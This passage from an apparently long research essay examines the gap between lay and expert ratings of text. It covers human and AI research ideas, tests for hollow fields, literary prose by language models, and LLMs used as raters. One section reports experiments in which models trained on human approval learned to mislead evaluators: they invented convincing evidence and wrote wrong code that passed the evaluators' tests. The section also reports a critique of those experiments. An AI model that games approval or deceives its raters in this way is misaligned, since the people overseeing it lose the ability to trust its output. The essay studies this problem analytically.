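| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The ratings of the AI ideas fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended up ahead on all four measures, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once. All except the difference in novelty are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. These results therefore don't establish that the human ideas were better in the end. They also aren't evidence that the two kinds of idea were equally good, because nobody ran an equivalence test.

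The researchers who carried out the ideas don't seem to have caused the drop. They made about three changes to each idea, such as switching datasets, and left the proposed methods alone. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

In comments written before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting it would be if it did. Reviewers who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the study's reasoning step by step, attributes the difference to both the ideas and the judges.

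Experts in the right field can overrate a proposal when they judge it from its text alone. If a lay panel had given the AI ideas an average of 6 for depth, then with the effectiveness rating as E, the gap would have been 0 before the experiments and about 1.9 after them. If lay readers had given the human ideas 4.8, their gap would have been about 0 both before and after.

The comparison is limited because an idea that fails isn't necessarily hollow. It can be clear, defensible and original but wrong. The reviewers were also predicting results, which is harder than judging whether a text is meaningful, and all the ideas were about prompting language models. Some of the weakness may have been visible beforehand. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that early studies found people saw LLM-generated ideas as highly novel but often less feasible or well grounded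 than human ones.

### The hollow-field objection

The reviewers' mistakes were discovered because experiments can fail. In a field without such checks, experts could admire hollow work indefinitely. Its doctorates, publications and nominations would go to people who admire such work, so the recruitment procedure described earlier would select the people with the worst judgement.

In the model with invented numbers, lay readers gave a hollow text that looks deep (S = −2, A = 3) an L of 1.4. If experts in its field respond to substance and appearance exactly as lay readers do, E is also 1.4 and the gap is 0. If they ignore substance and respond more strongly to appearance (c = 0, d = 0.9), E is 2.7 and the gap is −1.3, which would make the text seem better than the public realises.

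This is the most serious objection to the gap, because it applies to the texts people would most like to test. It is also easy to abuse. Nguyen mentions that critics have accused whole practices of fraud, including wine appreciation, Freudian psychology and modern art, with varying success, and that free jazz is an easy target for people who don't enjoy it. Anyone who accuses a field needs evidence from outside it, and there are four plausible ways to get it.

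#### Experts from adjoining fields

A researcher could add experts from a neighbouring subject to the panel. Philosophers, for example, can judge the philosophical arguments in cultural studies, and Boghossian and Nagel say they have often found them sloppy. The best experts to add are those who depend on the field and whose own results outsiders can check. Nguyen trusts particle physics because nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. But he can't think of anyone outside aesthetics who depends on a jazz critic's judgement.

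Using experts from neighbouring fields as raters is unfair to sound work that they can't read. Nguyen says that a good proof in number theory looks to him just like mechanically generated garbage. In *Throwing a spanner in the text*, Sokal (1996) recalls wondering, before his hoax, whether he failed to understand literary theory because of his own inadequacy. Raters who couldn't follow difficult work would give it a low E, and if lay readers were impressed, it would get a large gap it didn't deserve.

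Experts in neighbouring fields may also be rivals. Boghossian and Nagel report that people in cultural studies dismissed such criticism as turf protection. Eminence in a rigorous subject also doesn't guarantee good sense outside it. The historian of science Mara Beller quotes the physicist Max Born, who seriously suggested that lessons from physics might help people understand social and political relations.

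Experts from neighbouring fields should rate only the claims in their own subject, as a physicist could have done with the physics in Sokal's hoax paper. This protects specialised work from raters who don't understand it, but it leaves the rest of the text to the experts whose judgement is in doubt.

#### Paraphrases and consequences

Experts who find substance in a text should be able to say what it is. A researcher could ask each of them to write the text's main claim in plain words, along with something that would have to be different if the claim were false. Other experts would then try to match the paraphrases to the texts. With five texts on the same topic, guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so a result near 20% would suggest that each expert had found a different meaning, or that the texts had no distinct claims.

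Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it. Clever readers can supply a meaning that the text lacks, as Dalton did with a randomly generated sentence about wholeness, and readers who share a doctrine may even supply the same meaning. The test is also slow, and some sound work will do badly on it. For example, a plain statement of a theorem may need a chapter of definitions, and a good essay on a poem may be meant mainly to help readers hear the tone of one line.

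Experts could be allowed to point to parts of a text instead of paraphrasing it. Nguyen imagines a friend who shows him details in artworks that he had missed and can then see for himself. A critic could likewise show outsiders the lines that support a reading and ask whether they notice the effect. This is fairer to criticism, though a persuasive critic might get people to see things that aren't there.

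#### Scrambled versions

Another test is to damage a text and see whether its admirers notice. The damaged version must stay grammatical, so a researcher might swap the key concepts, reverse some of the claims or attach conclusions to the wrong arguments. Each expert would see both versions of an unfamiliar text and try to pick the original. If 12 experts were all guessing, 10 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, so 10 correct answers would be good evidence that the content matters to them.

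If experts do no better than chance at telling original texts from altered ones, across many texts, their ratings can't depend much on the texts' content. This would be the strongest evidence for the objection. But the test can be unfair, because rearranging a set of aphorisms may not make it any worse, and a competent mathematician may overlook a small change in a long proof.

Passing the test may show only that experts recognise the rules of their field. An astrologer could probably tell a correctly drawn horoscope from one with Mars and Venus swapped, even if nothing true about people can be learned from either.

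#### Later results

Waiting to see what comes of a text is the most convincing test when it is available, but it is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for carrying out each idea, and $50 for each review. That comes to about $2,900 per idea, excluding computing costs, even though they had deliberately kept the projects small.

Results may also depend on luck or arrive too late to help. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who sees the mortgage crash as a sign that outsiders struggled to check high-end finance. In literary criticism, the later results are mostly citations and imitations by other critics. These don't answer the objection, because a hollow field would also produce plenty of both.

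The four tests don't deserve equal weight. Failing to recognise scrambled texts should count heavily against a panel. If researchers in neighbouring fields are unimpressed by the panel, that should count for little unless they checked specific claims. If none of these tests can be run in a field, the researcher can report that experts and lay readers agree about a text, but not that the text is sound.

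### Negative gaps

Experts sometimes rate a text higher than lay readers do, which makes the gap negative. The clearest case is a terse proof. It has no introduction and no remarks about why the theorem matters, so a lay reader sees only half a page of symbols. Nonsense physics got low ratings for profundity, and real mathematics may be rated no higher. The plain tax guide described earlier also has a negative gap, though lay readers can understand it.

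Three invented texts show why a negative gap isn't always a compliment.

| Text | L | E | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct proof | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Dull, hollow article that its own field admires | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Confused student essay | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The third text is a bad essay that lay readers rate only slightly lower than experts do. Its low E makes the poor quality obvious, whereas the gap alone would suggest that the essay is slightly underrated. The hollow article is harder to detect because its E is high, like the proof's. Distinguishing the two requires one of the tests above.

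### Why G needs E beside it

A gap of 0 is compatible with every value of the expert rating, E. Larger gaps in either direction narrow the possible values. Both ratings run from −3 to 3, so a gap of 5 is possible only if E is −2 or lower, and a gap of −5 only if E is 2 or higher. A table that lists only gaps would therefore give readers the least information about E for texts with a gap of 0, which are the ones that seem to have done best.

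Publishing the gap alone would also reward the wrong kind of revision. Suppose a hollow essay has an L of 2 and an E of −2, for a gap of 4. If its author rewrites it in dull prose, L might fall to −2 while E stays the same. The new gap of 0 is correct, because the essay no longer seems deep, but the essay has no more substance than before. The same problem arises when the gap shrinks after fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a chosen set of texts. Readers need E to tell whether the model's writing has gained substance or just stopped sounding profound.

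## The gap in text written by language models

Developers train most language models partly on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters aren't experts, the training rewards something close to L, the lay rating, whether or not the expert rating E rises with it.

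The earlier model of lay ratings, L = aS + bA, shows when this would widen the gap. Suppose lay ratings follow substance (S) weakly, with a = 0.2, and the look of depth (A) more strongly, with b = 0.6, while expert ratings (E) equal substance. Making a text look one point deeper raises both L and the gap by 0.6. Adding one point of substance raises L by 0.2 and E by 1, so the gap falls by 0.8. The reward for looking deep is three times the reward for substance, and substance may also be harder to produce. But where lay readers recognise substance well, as they did with circular explanations in the 2008 neuroscience experiment, the same training could teach a model to explain things properly.

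### A test with answers that can be checked

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on tasks with known answers. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a model trained on public votes for chatbot answers or one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. Another small model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

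Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew the programming language judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
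| Questions, public votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, so approval minus correctness grew in all three set-ups. This difference is a version of the gap, with an answer key in place of the experts. After training on judgements of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

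The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, wrong outputs misled people far less often. Their evaluators were experienced people in a hurry, not lay readers, so the experiment compares quick judgements with checked ones.

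Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound right. In their reruns of the original set-up, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

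Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing passages. But when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. The newer model or the way they prompted it must therefore explain part of the difference.

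The critics didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model, although the training program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that such cuts are common and that withholding the passage imitates raters with no time to check it. Both sides accept that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead people. They disagree about how much this happens in ordinary training, and these experiments don't settle that question.

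### Writers and general readers on the same passages

An experiment on literary prose comes closer to the two-panel design. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and general readers to compare passages by people and by language models, without telling them which were which. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) describe the same experiment with a smaller lay panel and add interviews with the writers.

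The 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each passage, they got 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what to write about. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions.

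For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They paired each excerpt with a summary so that the model learned to turn a summary into that author's prose. They left the passage it would later have to imitate out of the training data.

Three of the writers judged each pair of passages, though never their own work, and chose the better written one. In the companion paper, five lay judges, drawn from 131, did the same for each pair. A majority vote decided each group's choice. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

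| | Experts | Lay judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models (150 pairs) | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 points |
| Fine-tuned model (90 pairs) | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 points |

The AI passages became more popular with both groups, and the gap shrank because the experts' share rose by 45 points while the lay judges' rose by 13. A gap can also shrink because a text no longer impresses lay readers.

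Everyone chose between an AI passage and a human one, so these percentages aren't values of L and E. The difference between the two panels' percentages measures how much more they disagree about AI writing than about human writing. It would be around zero if both kinds of writing had the same gap, even a large one.

The 6.7-point difference also doesn't show that experts and lay readers had come to agree. With 90 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points if the two panels' verdicts are treated as independent. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 516 general readers, about 20 for each pair, and analysed every judgement separately instead of taking majorities. In that analysis, writers had a 58% chance of choosing the fine-tuned model's passage and general readers had a 70% chance, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

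The published odds ratios imply that the corresponding figures for the prompted models were about 27% and 57%. On this analysis, the difference fell from about 31 points to 12, a smaller drop than the table shows. Majority voting exaggerated the change by pushing the experts' shares further from 50%.

#### Agreement within each group

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For writing quality, the writers' kappa was 0.41 with the prompted models and 0.67 with the fine-tuned one. For the 516 general readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12.

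If kappa is roughly the correlation between two judges, we can apply the formula for panel size. With a kappa of 0.08, reliability is about 0.3 for a panel of five lay judges and about 0.6 for a panel of 19. The companion paper's lay verdict on any single pair is therefore mostly chance, but the average over many pairs can still be informative.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning made AI writing indistinguishable from human writing even for trained writers. The writers may well have been unable to tell which passage in each pair was AI-written, but they agreed more often about which was better. They should have agreed less often if the two passages had seemed equally good.

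#### What each group praised

Lay judges mostly praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. They sometimes called a passage moving or beautiful but seldom explained why. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for long sentences.

The experts gave longer reasons than the lay raters, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted the passages more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of the sentences. They also tended to notice the same things as each other. For example, two of them separately criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out what the scene already showed.

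The lay judges' reasons suggest that they liked the writing more because it was easy to read, as with the ChatGPT poems, than because it was obscure, so most of their choices aren't evidence of pseudo-profundity.

A passage that the fine-tuned model wrote in the style of Marilynne Robinson is a better candidate. It describes someone's absence as "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". One expert quoted this line while praising the passage's rhythm, and a lay judge called another sentence in the passage beautiful. The line sounds deep, but the idea that an absence can feel like a presence is familiar. An expert could reasonably admire the rhythm and still rate the line low for substance, but the experiment asked only which passage was better written.

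#### Better writing, or fewer warning signs?

The experts may have changed their verdict because fine-tuning made the writing better, or because it removed features they associate with bad machine prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for such features with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

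Among the prompted passages, the writers' odds of choosing a passage were about 7.5 times lower if it scored at the top of the detection scale than if it scored at the bottom. General readers didn't penalize high-scoring passages. The density of clichés statistically accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and the writers' choices. After fine-tuning, that share was 1.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

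So experts seem to have been reacting to something that fine-tuning removed. But the three features the researchers measured, including clichés, accounted for only about a quarter of the link, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified. Removing clichés can also improve the text, because a cliché often stands in for an observation the writer didn't make.

There is some evidence that the fine-tuned passages had merits too. Experts chose them over the human ones 58% of the time (95% interval roughly 52% to 63%), but should have chosen them half the time if the passages had only lost their faults and become as good as the human ones. However, one writer worried in the later interviews about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. This writer already knew which passages were by AI, which may have affected the memory.

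Neither explanation has much to do with substance, because the instructions supplied it. Both the writers and the models had to use the events and reflections of the original passage, which the summaries laid out, often in detail. Literary prose can add something through its choice of words, but most of the content was fixed in advance. If that is right, the experts' choices depended mainly on how the prose was written. This is reasonable when the question is which passage is better written, but it means these choices can't be used in place of E.

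To separate the two explanations, an editor could replace only the clichés in the prompted passages. New experts would rate the quality and substance of the original, edited and fine-tuned versions. If the edited passages scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones on quality, fewer warning signs would be the better explanation. The substance ratings would show whether editing or fine-tuning had also added substance.

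#### Other limits of the experiment

The writers who judged the passages had also written some of them. They never judged their own, but people from similar writing programmes may favour one another's work because they share a taste. This could have made the prompted models look worse, though it makes the preference for the fine-tuned model more striking. The fine-tuned model also had an advantage, because it was trained on everything an author had published, while the writers saw 20 excerpts.

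The two rows of the table differ in more than fine-tuning. The first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. All the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The two papers use the same writers and passages, so they should count as one experiment with two lay panels, not as a study and its replication.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The quiz had no expert panel, so it can't be used to measure the gap between expert and lay ratings.

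*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) collected expert and lay ratings of very short stories in Spanish, but these can't provide a gap either. Literary scholars rated stories by people, while a group made up mainly of reading enthusiasts rated stories by older AI systems. Subtracting one group's ratings from the other's would therefore mix differences between the readers with differences between the stories. Both groups used a questionnaire of 15 questions based on literary theory, which might still help an expert panel, though it also covers commercial potential, which isn't substance.

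### Could a model replace either panel?

Panels are slow and expensive, so a language model that could supply L or E would be convenient. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave several models the 30 random sentences and Chopra tweets from the second study by Pennycook and colleagues. On the same five-point scale, GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, and people's was 2.56.

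GPT-4 overrated mundane statements and motivational quotations about as much as it overrated pseudo-profound statements. This looks like general leniency, which calibration can remove. Most of the other models overrated the pseudo-profound statements in particular, which is harder to correct. Tk-Instruct underrated them, but it underrated the motivational quotations too.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help, but giving it one or three examples in the instructions lowered its ratings of the pseudo-profound statements to about the human level.

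If models stand in for the lay panel, L has to show which texts impress people, as well as match the human average. Within each type of statement, a one-point increase in a model's rating went with an increase of only 0.15 points in people's ratings. The models could tell a motivational quotation from a plain fact about babies, but their ratings were much less informative about which nonsense people would find deep.

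The version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF gave higher ratings than the version without it. This is a single comparison, but if RLHF makes models more likely to rate hollow text highly, using them to reward other models could widen the gap further. The models tested date from 2023, and newer ones might do much better. Anyone who wants to use a model as a panel should first test it on anchor texts, including hollow ones.

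The evidence for using models as expert raters is more encouraging. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, online workers and newer models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four questionnaires, three already published and one developed by the researchers. The table shows the median agreement across the questions, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. The last row is calculated from the results for each question.

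| Raters compared | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.58 |
| Experts with a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| Experts with online workers | 0.33 |
| Online workers with the model | 0.30 |

The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for experts and online workers, but the results for the individual questions support 0.33. The model agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but it resembled the online workers much less. A model that can stand in for an expert may therefore be a poor substitute for a lay reader. If a researcher used the same model for both panels, the gap could be small because L and E came from the same source.

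Agreement also depended on the question. Experts and the model agreed closely on whether the supporter had asked questions or given advice, both of which a rater can point to in the text. The model's agreement with the experts was only 0.17 on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's feelings, well below the experts' agreement with one another. Judging whether an essay says anything nontrivial seems closer to judging whether someone was dismissive. A model that agrees with experts will also reproduce their mistakes, so it can't help with a hollow field.

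The online workers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so the gap was positive, though it measured empathy rather than depth. But the people who had described their problems also rated the replies on nine of these questions, and on six of those the online workers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both non-expert groups may have been generous. Still, if the purpose of a reply is to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion matters more than an expert's, and the earlier defence of subtracting E from L doesn't apply.

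For now, the safest use of a model is probably to screen a large collection for texts that human panels should read. The researcher should also send the panels a random sample of the rest, to find out which texts the model missed.

### Missing understanding or the training signal

A model might write a hollow essay on Keats because it can't write a better one. Or it might be able to write a plain and sensible essay, but use grand phrases because it learned in training that people prefer them. In either case, lay readers could rate the essay 2 and experts could rate it −2, a gap of 4.

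Changing the training while keeping the starting model fixed is more informative. Wen and colleagues did this when they rewarded correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, so the original reward had left some of the model's ability unused. Experts also disliked GPT-4o's prose when it was only prompted, but preferred its prose after fine-tuning. The researchers gave it the content, though, so this is little evidence of whether it could have found something worth saying by itself.

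Ignorance and a reward for approval may be worse together than either is alone. In the question-answering experiment, the model usually had too little of the passage to work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so the model could earn a reward mainly by arguing persuasively. With the full passages, training on the same kind of reward produced more correct answers.

A direct test would train three copies of one model, the first on lay approval, the second on expert approval and the third, where possible, on checked answers. New lay and expert panels would then rate essays from all three copies and the original model, without knowing which model wrote each essay.

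| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lay approval raises L and leaves E unchanged | The training signal widened the gap |
| Expert approval raises E well above that of the other essays | The model could learn to do better, and the earlier signal didn't teach it to |
| E stays low whatever the reward | The model lacks knowledge or ability, or the training was too weak |

The second result would need checking, because a model trained on expert approval might learn to impress experts without saying more. Experts who did not help train the model should rate the final essays, and they should try to paraphrase what they admire. Even an essay that passes may repeat ideas from the model's training data, much as a student can recite a proof without understanding it. To test for understanding, the researcher would have to ask the model new questions about its essay, such as which of the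 essay's claims would fail if Keats had written the poem ten years earlier.
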